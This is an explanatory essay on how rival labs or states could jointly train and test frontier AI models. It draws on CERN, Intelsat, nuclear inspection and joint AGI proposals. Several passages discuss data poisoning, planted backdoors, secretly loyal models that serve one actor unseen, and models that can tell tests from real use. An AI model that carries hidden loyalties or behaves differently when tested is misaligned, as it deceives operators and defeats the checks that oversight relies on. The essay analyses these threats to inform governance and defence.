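# Joint training and testing of frontier AI models by labs or states that do not trust each other

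## What partners share and what they fear

In joint AI development, several companies or governments train or test one AI model together, each supplying something the others lack. This becomes difficult when the partners do not trust each other, as with competing laboratories or rival states.

A joint project might have three partners. The host owns tens of thousands of AI chips and the guarded site where they run. The data owner holds data found nowhere else, such as decades of hospital records. The AI developer brings the weights of an existing model (the numbers it learned in training) and the know-how to improve them. Together they could build a model that none could build alone. But the host could copy whatever passes through its machines. The data owner could slip in examples that train a hidden behaviour into the model. The developer could keep the data, or deliver a model that is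 secretly biased towards its home government. What would each partner need to be able to check before agreeing to take part?

The main reasons to pool resources are cost and a shortage of skilled people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer can each help only one of today's competing projects.

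### Where each partner touches the model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. Developers spend their money to produce these weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run and alter the model.

Developers first gather text and other material, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and sometimes remove dangerous knowledge. They then begin pre-training, the long first stage of training. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as taking weeks or months and using billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.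 During pre-training, the host's machines hold the data owner's records, the developer's training code and the partly trained weights at the same time.

Post-training, the shorter stage that shapes behaviour, turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on worked examples, or score its answers and reinforce the good ones. This takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour, and whoever writes the examples and sets the scores decides much of how the model will behave. So a partner with a small role in post-training may have more influence than one that supplied a large amount of text. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that companies, which know that outsiders try to tamper with public internet data, may underestimate what their own staff can do in post-training.

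Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. The tests are largely sets of questions and tasks, some to measure skill and some to provoke bad behaviour. An outside tester may have only black-box access, which means they can question the model but not see its weights or training data. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer who has them can train the model on them, which makes its score much less informative. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can also expose national security information. A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

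Finally, somebody has to run the model. Engineers add filters, tools and a user interface, and every question and answer passes through the operator's chips. Without special protection, the operator can read this traffic or substitute a different model behind the same interface. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that a state offering its model to another over the internet could supply continuous evidence that the hardware is in the agreed configuration and that nobody is copying the user's data.

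### Steering and taking

The partners fear two things, covert steering and extraction. Covert steering means secretly making the shared model act in one partner's interest. Extraction means taking another partner's weights, data or know-how without permission. Information security specialists have long treated these as separate problems, calling the first integrity and the second confidentiality. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies both terms to AI, using confidentiality to mean keeping weights, training data and proprietary algorithms from leaking, and integrity to mean preventing secret or unauthorised changes.

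A protection against theft can be useless against tampering, and vice versa. If the partners run the whole training process in a sealed system that nobody can inspect, the weights are safe from thieves, but the data owner can still include planted examples among the legitimate ones. If they instead keep a perfect public log of every change to the model, tampering becomes very hard to hide, but a technician can still copy the weights onto a storage drive and walk out with them.

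The dangers also differ in whether partners can reverse them. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes what it calls the copy problem, in which the recipient of shared information controls its use and only law or social pressure can restrain them. So partners cannot undo an extraction, whereas they can in principle retrain or discard a steered model, but only if somebody notices the steering.

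The most obvious thing a partner could steal is the model's weights, but it could also steal the training methods. RAND (2026), the American policy research organisation, has extended its earlier framework for securing weights to cover these methods. A partner can also use distillation, which requires no break-in: it trains its own model on the shared model's answers until the copy has similar abilities. Joint work can also expose sensitive information that has little to do with AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of joint research on how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, which could require that country to describe the infrastructure to a rival.

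Steering can be crude or very subtle. At the crude end, a partner might spoil the model so that nobody gets much use from it. It might also poison the model, which means adding training data meant to plant a behaviour. Poisoning might create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a condition known to whoever planted it. A secret loyalty goes further. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a state or a company executive, without operators, auditors or users knowing of it. *AI Integrity* describes the most severe long-term case as a model that would work out for itself how to serve that actor, without needing a trigger. It judges that current models can't yet do this, and leaves open whether poisoned pre-training data could produce so precise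 a result.

### How bad a partner to plan for

Cryptographers sort untrustworthy participants by what they are willing to do. A semi-honest partner follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives to learn secrets. A malicious partner also breaks the procedure, by sending false data, altering code, or quitting at the worst moment. Defences that assume partners follow the procedure take fewer resources, but they fail against anyone who breaks it. A semi-honest partner with access can carry out extraction, while covert steering nearly always takes a malicious partner.

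The covert adversary falls in between, cheating only where it expects to get away with it. Harack and colleagues plan for states of this sort. That assumption seems reasonable for governments with reputations and treaties to lose, and it makes the chance of detection matter as much as the strength of any barrier to cheating. It fits less well where a single successful theft would be worth the scandal.

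The risks also depend on who the partner is. Rival firms keep secrets to stay ahead, though Brundage observes that staff constantly moving between companies already makes this hard. Firms can usually sue each other, but governments have no comparable court that can make a rival return stolen weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a US-led project open to allies but not to adversaries, because including an adversary would carry an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. An ally is less likely to betray the project but may still want a copy of the weights for its own industry.

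Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about joint projects in general. They judge that agreements to pool AI resources can be verified even today, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. They are more cautious about agreements in which one state gives knowledge or resources to another, because the sender has to tolerate the risk of later misuse. The three-partner project combines both kinds of agreement, since the partners pool chips and money, but anyone who gets to see the data and know-how can take them away.

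Bucknall and colleagues note that a leading state may refuse to cooperate because the work would help its rival catch up. The rival could catch up this way even if every partner followed every rule.

### The incorruptible referee

Cryptography's standard benchmark for joint work among parties that distrust each other is an imaginary referee whom nobody can bribe, hack or threaten. Each party gives the referee its input in private. The referee does the agreed calculation and gives each party only the result due to it. No party can see another's input, alter the calculation, base its own input on the others', or get its result while denying the others theirs.

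Now remove the referee and let the parties follow some real procedure among themselves. Cryptographers count the procedure as secure if a cheat can do no more harm in it than the same cheat could have done with the referee present. (For some tasks they accept a weaker standard, under which a cheat may collect its result and then stop the others from getting theirs.)

In the three-partner project, the referee would receive the records, the old weights and the training method, run the training on incorruptible chips, and return a model. This would be a great improvement, but it would still leave two gaps that no substitute for the referee closes on its own.

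One gap is that the referee calculates with whatever it receives. If two people ask it which of them earns more, either can win by naming an absurd salary, and a partner in a joint training run can similarly supply poisoned data. The other gap is what the output reveals. Two people who learn only the average of their salaries can each work out the other's salary. If the referee returns the new weights to all three partners, all three can copy them. If it returns only answers to questions, the partners can still use those answers to distill the model. However good their technology is, the partners therefore have to agree on what the result should be and who gets it.

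Each available safeguard replaces the hypothetical referee with mathematics, hardware or an institution, which mostly shifts trust rather than removing it. Secure multiparty computation, for example, uses mathematics to let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, but it assumes that not too many of them are colluding. Some chips can sign a statement about which software they are running (attestation), but the parties must then trust the chip's maker. An institution with inspectors and rules requires trust in the inspectors. Trask and colleagues call this last case the recursive oversight problem, since an overseer who sees everything is one more party who could misuse that access.

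### Four questions for any arrangement

Brundage wants any shared project to make very clear who can know things and who can change the model's behaviour. Trask and colleagues break the same concern into five parts. Input privacy and output privacy cover what others can see, or can work out from the result. Input verification and output verification cover whether anyone can confirm where information came from and how it was processed. Flow governance covers who has the authority to change the arrangement. For a joint AI project, the practical questions are what each partner puts in, who can see it, who can change the model, and who would notice a change.

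With no safeguards at all, the answers for the three partners look roughly like this.

| Partner | Puts in | Can see | Can change the model by | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Chips, power, site | Records, code, weights and later the users' questions | Altering code or weights on its own machines | Perhaps nobody, since the host also keeps the logs |
| Data owner | Records | The finished model's answers | Planting examples among the records | The developer, if it may read the records |
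| Developer | Old weights, training method | Records and the whole training run | Almost any step, above all post-training | The others, if they test well and know what to look for |

The host is in the strongest position, even though it contributes no AI knowledge. The data owner sees the least and can never take back the data it shares.

### Why hiding gets in the way of checking

The data owner's row also shows the basic conflict. The developer can look for planted examples if it may read the records, but the data owner wants to keep those records from it. Trask and colleagues describe this as a general tension between privacy and verification. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff in arms control, where an inspector who visits a military base to count warheads may also learn how to attack it.

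In federated learning, each data holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the resulting weights to a coordinator, who combines them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists three threats: participants who send poisoned contributions, a coordinator who pries into honest ones, and a coordinator who falsifies the combination. Each threat has known remedies, but the remedies are not compatible with each other.

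The usual defence against poisoned contributions is to compare each with the rest and drop the odd ones out. Lesaignoux and colleagues treat a contribution as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and measure how far two arrows *x* and *y* point the same way:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The coordinator compares each contribution with the sum of all contributions and leaves out those that score below a threshold.

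This is easy on visible numbers, but each comparison takes a lot of computation when the numbers are encrypted. An ordinary program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs, but a program working on hidden values has to go through all of them, because stopping early would reveal where the difference lies. Other common filters sort long lists or find medians, which takes many comparisons. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that a coordinator defending against malicious clients has less to filter on when it receives only encrypted contributions, because it cannot inspect them.

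Lesaignoux and colleagues do not try to solve all three problems at once. Their coordinator sees every contribution unencrypted, which a hospital or an intelligence service might well refuse to allow. They also assume that at most half the participants are malicious. In a group of three, that allows for only one malicious participant, and two who colluded could make the honest one look like the outlier.

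Verification and secrecy do not always conflict. Harack and colleagues observe that a check demonstrating compliance and revealing nothing else would involve no tradeoff. Trask and colleagues give the example of a sniffer dog, which can clear a bag without anyone learning what is in it. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince a checker that a statement about a secret is true without disclosing the secret. Lesaignoux and colleagues use such proofs to let the public confirm that the coordinator applied the agreed filter, while hiding contributions from everyone but the coordinator. This secrecy also helps the defence, because attackers who never learn which contributions failed find it harder to adjust theirs gradually toward the filter's threshold.

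The proof shows only that the filter ran as agreed. A poisoned contribution built to pass the filter will still pass, with a valid proof attached. To be sure that the finished model contains no hidden behaviour, the partners would have to prove a negative, which Harack and colleagues consider far harder than showing that something exists.

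## CERN, Intelsat and joint nuclear inspection

People who design joint AI projects often look back to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. In both cases, states built expensive machines together. Nuclear inspection, in which states have measured each other's explosions, is closer to the problem of checking something that its owner wants to hide. The risks to compare in each case are what a partner could have stolen and what it could have changed without the others noticing.

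### A laboratory with no secrets

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. According to Hoos and Irgens, they did so because their best scientists were leaving for the United States and no European country could rival the superpowers alone. Hoos and Irgens sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants something similar for AI.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states promise to help scientists and technical information move between them, but no state has to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security. Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952, could therefore join without opening its weapons laboratories.

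Each member state has one vote on the Council, CERN's governing body, whatever it pays. A simple majority settles ordinary questions. Approving a major new programme or appointing a director-general requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires all of them to agree. Contributions follow national income, averaged over three years, so a large economy pays many times what a small one does. A state that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. Members can opt out of some programmes, in which case they don't pay for them and usually can't vote on them.

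The convention also bars staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government, and governments promise not to influence them. The article provides no way to catch anyone who breaks this rule. That probably didn't matter much at CERN, since a physicist who secretly reported to a ministry at home could have told it little that CERN wasn't going to publish anyway.

### How cooperation with Russia ended

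Russia had observer status at CERN but was never a member. Its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement. The Council suspended the observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, but left the agreement in place. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew its agreements with Russia and Belarus. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

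Moving people and tasks away from Russian institutes took much longer than the vote. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Colleagues spent more than two years helping some of them find posts elsewhere, giving priority to those who could not safely go home and those the accelerator or the experiments needed. About 90 found posts that let them stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian contributions to running costs, and 50 million francs' worth of planned Russian contributions to upgrades.

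Some cooperation continued. The Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, applies to institutes, not nationalities, so Russian scientists with posts elsewhere could carry on. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries. CERN's guidance page for JINR researchers, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, says that restrictions from March 2022 remain in place. Existing projects continue, but the two organisations can't start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved may take part.

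Critics want CERN to end its link with JINR too. Physics Today reports that Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. Supporters of the link see it as a channel of communication that would be hard to reopen.

The institutes that left CERN could not take the detectors with them, and one detector still contains brass from more than a million old Soviet naval shell casings. The scientists took their knowledge, much of which CERN had already published. If the joint product had been a file of AI model weights, every departing institute could have left with a complete copy.

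### Would CERN's rules work for weights?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The centre adds that the idea is still ambiguous, since such a body might train frontier models, build socially useful applications, or do basic research, including on safety.

CERN's rules would be a poor fit for a laboratory that trained frontier models. CERN had little that anyone could steal, because it gave its results away and a particle accelerator is too large to carry off. Model weights are expensive to produce but cost very little to copy. A laboratory that followed CERN's publication rule would have to release its weights to everyone, which would remove the motive for theft but permanently give the model to every government and criminal group.

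If a joint AI laboratory kept CERN's voting rules but guarded its model weights, it would have something far more tempting to steal than anything at CERN, and its staff would come from every partner. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. At a multinational laboratory, that help might come from governments that the other partners suspect.

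Covert steering has no close parallel at CERN either. A dishonest team could have falsified data, but two teams with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, found the Higgs boson in 2012, so each could check the other's result. A falsified discovery also could not have gone on to act for the country behind it, as a covertly steered AI model could.

Supporters of the model mostly value features other than publication. Hoos and Irgens trace CERN's success to six attributes: a founding treaty, independence from companies and single nations, a governing body with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term public money, one physical site, and scientists who visit temporarily. A laboratory that kept its model weights secret could have all six, and would still meet their main goal of stopping Europe from depending on AI developed elsewhere. Hoos and Irgens criticise the European Commission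 for describing a set of supercomputers and funding calls as "akin to a CERN for AI".

This is a fair reply on governance, but Hoos and Irgens do not discuss who would hold the weights, and the attributes they describe have conflicting effects on security. A single site is easier to guard than twelve, but visiting scientists who take their experience back to their home institutions and companies could easily leak training methods.

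The CERN model fits much better if the joint laboratory does basic research and publishes it, because there is then little to steal and outsiders can check the results. But other developers would still be training the frontier AI models.

### Intelsat and the American vote

Intelsat is closer to a frontier AI project in two respects: it sold a valuable service, and one partner was far ahead of the rest. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It had the technology and money to build the system alone, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out, but a system imposed by one country would have won it fewer friends. (Forethought, a research organisation, has also drawn on Intelsat for a proposed joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches the most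 capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.)

Intelsat's founders signed temporary agreements in August 1964. The British printing of the text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists each member's quota, which set its share of the costs, its share of the ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61 votes out of 100, Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and the Vatican had 0.05.

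The governing committee tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 votes in addition to those of the United States, the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European government had to agree. But for some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes after sixty days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay work to launch the first satellites, but they couldn't stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States.

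New members could take at most 17% of the original quotas, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. At worst, the American share would be:

61 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6

So the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined. (Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's annex has 61.0. The difference matters, because a share of 60.1% could have slipped just below half.)

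The United States also ran the system through Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962. Comsat held the American quota and managed the design, construction and operation of the satellites under the committee's policies. Its equivalent in a joint AI project would be both host and developer.

Intelsat members had little need to steal satellite technology. Under the Intelsat agreement published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, new contracts normally had to give every member access to the resulting inventions and technical data, and let members use them without royalties, though only for Intelsat's own system. The sharing rule excluded everything to do with launchers, which can, with some changes, carry nuclear warheads. This kept the most dangerous technology from being shared, but it also gave the partners a reason to develop their own launchers. European governments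 decided in 1973 to build Ariane, partly because they could not count on American launchers.

Tampering seems to have been a smaller worry. Members could own and run their own ground stations, and would have noticed at once if a satellite stopped carrying calls, but they would have been much less likely to notice the operator listening in. The interim agreement let committee members inspect account books, which would not have helped them detect eavesdropping. The Europeans were annoyed about money instead. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its budget there.

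### Handing over control

The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the new rules took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Permanent agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | Largest member plus 12.5 votes, or in some cases 8.5 after sixty days | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
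| Day-to-day manager | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Assembly of member states | None | One vote each |

Under the permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), a proposal could pass in two ways. The first required two-thirds of the votes, and the United States, with 40%, could block that alone. The second required the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

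The Intelsat agreement also exempts separate satellites that a member sets up solely for national security, so members could join without giving up secret systems of their own.

Intelsat worked by its own standards. It covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and remained an intergovernmental body until its members privatised it in 2001. It also shows that a dominant partner can agree to give up control on a timetable. Such a handover would be harder to ensure with AI, because a developer that stopped managing a shared model could secretly keep a copy of the weights. When Comsat's management contract ended, Intelsat had the satellites and Comsat had no duplicate set.

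### The space station's separate modules

The partners in the International Space Station avoided many of these disputes by keeping their property separate. Under their 1998 agreement, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states each register the modules they supply, and keep jurisdiction and control over those modules and over their own nationals on board. The partners normally share the data they need to join the modules together and keep the crew safe, but can restrict the use of detailed design and manufacturing data.

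This works because a module is still a separate object after it docks. Training, by contrast, mixes every partner's data into the same weights, so no partner can identify its own contribution afterwards.

### Measuring a rival's bomb

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later they had still not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet scientists preferred seismology, which works from far away. American officials wanted to measure from right beside the bomb, because the same explosion shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others.

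In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure the size of a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. The scientists lowered an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. An instrument sent pulses down the cable and timed the echoes from the far end. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed more and more of the cable, and the echoes came back sooner. The rate at which the cable shortened gave the speed of the shock wave, from which the scientists could calculate the size of the explosion.

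Equipment so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design. The visitors, meanwhile, were measuring in a hole that their hosts had drilled, in rock that their hosts knew better. The verification rules that the two governments signed in 1990 addressed both concerns. The hosts could fit a device that stopped revealing signals from reaching the visitors' recorders. The visitors also had to bring two identical sets of equipment, so that the hosts could choose one for use and examine the other. In turn, the visitors could examine rock samples and watch the installation. The treaty came into force that December.

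It helped a great deal that the whole dispute was about a single number. Neither side needed to know how the other's bomb worked.

### A box that both sides have to trust

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The inspectors would need to confirm that each sealed container held weapon plutonium. But the plutonium might still have the shape of a weapon part, which is secret, and IAEA inspectors can come from almost any country.

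Their solution was an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed answer. It works roughly like this:

1. The owner places the sealed container in the measuring equipment.
2. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies reveal which forms of plutonium are present. Another counts neutrons, which help to show how much there is.
3. These readings could reveal secrets about the design, so they go straight to a computer inside a shielded cabinet, and nobody sees them.
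4. The computer compares them with thresholds that both sides have agreed. Is there plutonium? Is there less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons? Does the mass exceed an agreed minimum?
5. A green or red light shows the answer to each question, and the equipment erases the readings.

The owner fears that a hidden transmitter or memory chip in the box could pass the full readings to a foreign government. The inspector fears that the box could give false results, for example by showing green whenever somebody presses a concealed switch. Either side could calm its own fears by building the box itself, but that would make the other side more suspicious. The inspectors also cannot take the box home to examine it after a measurement, because the owner will worry that it has stored the readings.

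The usual answer is to design the box together, keep it simple, and test it on harmless samples whose contents everybody knows. Random choice also helps deter an owner that fears getting caught, as with the duplicate equipment for nuclear tests. Suppose the owner builds ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the owner has rigged one box, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the inspectors open it. If the owner has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to open at least one.

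All this assumes that the inspectors can recognise a rigged box when they open it. That is difficult with modern electronics, because an altered chip can look exactly like an unaltered one. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, at Princeton University, tried to get around this by building an information barrier with the 6502, a processor from 1975. They reasoned that nobody making chips in the 1970s would have thought to plant a hidden flaw for use in future warhead inspections.

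### Built but not put into use

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used a real plutonium weapon component to demonstrate a working information barrier to Russian visitors. Scientists at Sarov, one of Russia's main weapons laboratories, built another with American support and demonstrated it in 2009.

By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. It had produced a model inspection agreement, but neither the United States nor Russia brought one into force. The main obstacle seems to have been political. New leaders in both countries were less interested in formal inspection, and the arms treaty they signed in May 2002 had no verification rules of its own.

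Suspicion can also end this kind of work without proof of theft. From 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together on guarding nuclear material, and built a model storage site in Beijing with American cameras, locks and barcodes. American officials approved the topics in advance, checked the visitors' backgrounds and limited which parts of the laboratories they could enter. In 1999 a congressional committee alleged that China had used such contacts for espionage, and the exchange stopped. Critics have since challenged many of the committee's core claims.

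The value of an information barrier depends on what it measures. Even with plutonium, three green lights show that the container holds enough of the right metal, but they don't show that the metal came from a real warhead. Nobody yet knows what to measure to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI model. A barrier could still report something narrower, such as a model's score on a secret set of questions. Some proposed model tests do this inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. The two sides then have to trust a chip instead of a cabinet. The 6502 processor has a few thousand transistors, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions, any of which could be part of a backdoor.

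## Proposals for a joint AGI project

Several researchers have drafted plans for states to build the most powerful AI systems together. They disagree most about whether to include rivals. A rival inside the project could steal from it or tamper with it, while one left out might race to build its own systems.

Most of the plans are about AGI, but they define it differently. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that the term has no agreed definition, and quote one from OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee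 would decide when AI had met this definition.

### A single legal laboratory

MAGIC is an early, strict version of the idea. Only one secure facility in the world could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing, and cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would enforce the limit. The facility would begin with safer equivalents of existing models and move on to more capable ones only after proving these safe.

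The project's security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that recruiting from every country conflicts with keeping secrets. They suggest opening the ban to all countries but limiting the most advanced research to a few people. That would reduce the risk of theft, but a government with nobody involved in that research would have to take the finished model on trust, after giving up the right to build its own.

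The MAGIC paper does not address whether governments would agree to any of this. Later proposals focus more on what the most powerful states would want in return.

### One laboratory for the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China would both be safer if they got equally powerful AI at the same time. In a race, a country that expects the other to gain permanent military superiority through AI has a reason to attack before that happens.

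They don't think ordinary arms control would work for advanced AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth it might have produced. The leading country would give up much less by sharing its model, because a model is a file and the country could keep using its own copy. But each government would have little reason to believe it had received the other's best model, since its rival could develop a better one in secret and share an inferior version.

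Their answer is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other. It would merge a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one (for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek"), pooling their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it, so that it had the best researchers and the most chips in the world. As long as no secret project could match it, each country would know that the model it received was at the frontier.

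The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise, a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies and would gain little from having the same model. This split may be the hardest condition to meet, because American controls on chip exports have been meant to keep China behind in computing power, and each country would need to know how many chips the other had.

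Goldstein and Salib also count leaks as a benefit. At house parties, Silicon Valley researchers share ideas that their employers would rather keep secret. These leaks are a problem for competing companies, but they are useful between two states that both need to stay level, because neither falls behind when both have an idea, and both have more to build on. Such leaks also aren't really theft if the partners have already agreed to share the ideas.

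This prevents much of the theft between the two partners, but not theft by anyone else. It also weakens the answer to the fear that one partner will secretly build a better model. A researcher could take the joint laboratory's methods home to a secret national project, which would then add its own improvements. If its government also held the shared weights, the secret project could start from those and pay only for the extra training. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest if progress depends mainly on having the most people and chips in one place, and much weaker if a small team with a good idea can improve on a finished model.

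Goldstein and Salib do not discuss backdoors in the shared base model, although both countries' versions could inherit one. Sharing a base discourages crude sabotage, because the saboteur's own country would have to use the spoiled model too. But people who planted a backdoor could use it against the other country's version at little risk to their own. Each country could fine-tune how its model talked about politics, but neither could be sure of removing a behaviour it didn't know about. Goldstein and Salib also don't say where the training computers would be located or who would approve changes to the training code, which would largely determine how easy such tampering was.

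So far, the two governments have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, which they announced after a state visit in September 2026, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it the AI dialogue. Neither the talks nor the channel requires either side to share a model.

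### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes starting with a smaller and friendlier group. The nine founding states would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are home to essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Taiwan also has essential chip factories, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

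The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Non-members that respected this limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

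The United States might share control of a technology in which it leads because its allies would provide money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and it would still make most of the decisions. The allies could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to build a competing system, much as European countries created Airbus to challenge Boeing. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

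The plan's author calls it work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing it, partly because of a growing expectation that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. But the plan describes its votes and mechanisms in unusual detail, so readers can work out what each founder could do.

### Who could block a major decision

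Each member's voting power would match its equity, or ownership share. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23% to later members, including companies.

Most questions would be decided by a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting its alignment targets, the basic rules for how it should behave.

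The United States couldn't pass a major decision alone with 52% of the votes, but it could block one, because the other 48% is less than two-thirds. The nine founders together would have 67% (52% + 15%), only a third of a percentage point above two-thirds. If one ally refused, the rest would probably need support from later members.

The eight allies would have too few votes to block anything by votes alone. But under the founders' rule, any four of them could stop a major decision, even though those four would hold only 7.5% of the votes if the eight had equal shares.

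| Who objects | Share of votes | Enough to block by votes? | Enough to block under the founders' rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Yes | No |
| Any four other founders | About 7.5% | No | Yes |
| All eight other founders | 15% | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Yes | Yes |

These figures assume that every share carries a vote. In fact, companies could buy shares but would get no votes, so their purchases would increase everyone else's voting power. If companies held a fraction *c* of the equity, the American share of the votes would be:

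0.52 / (1 − *c*)

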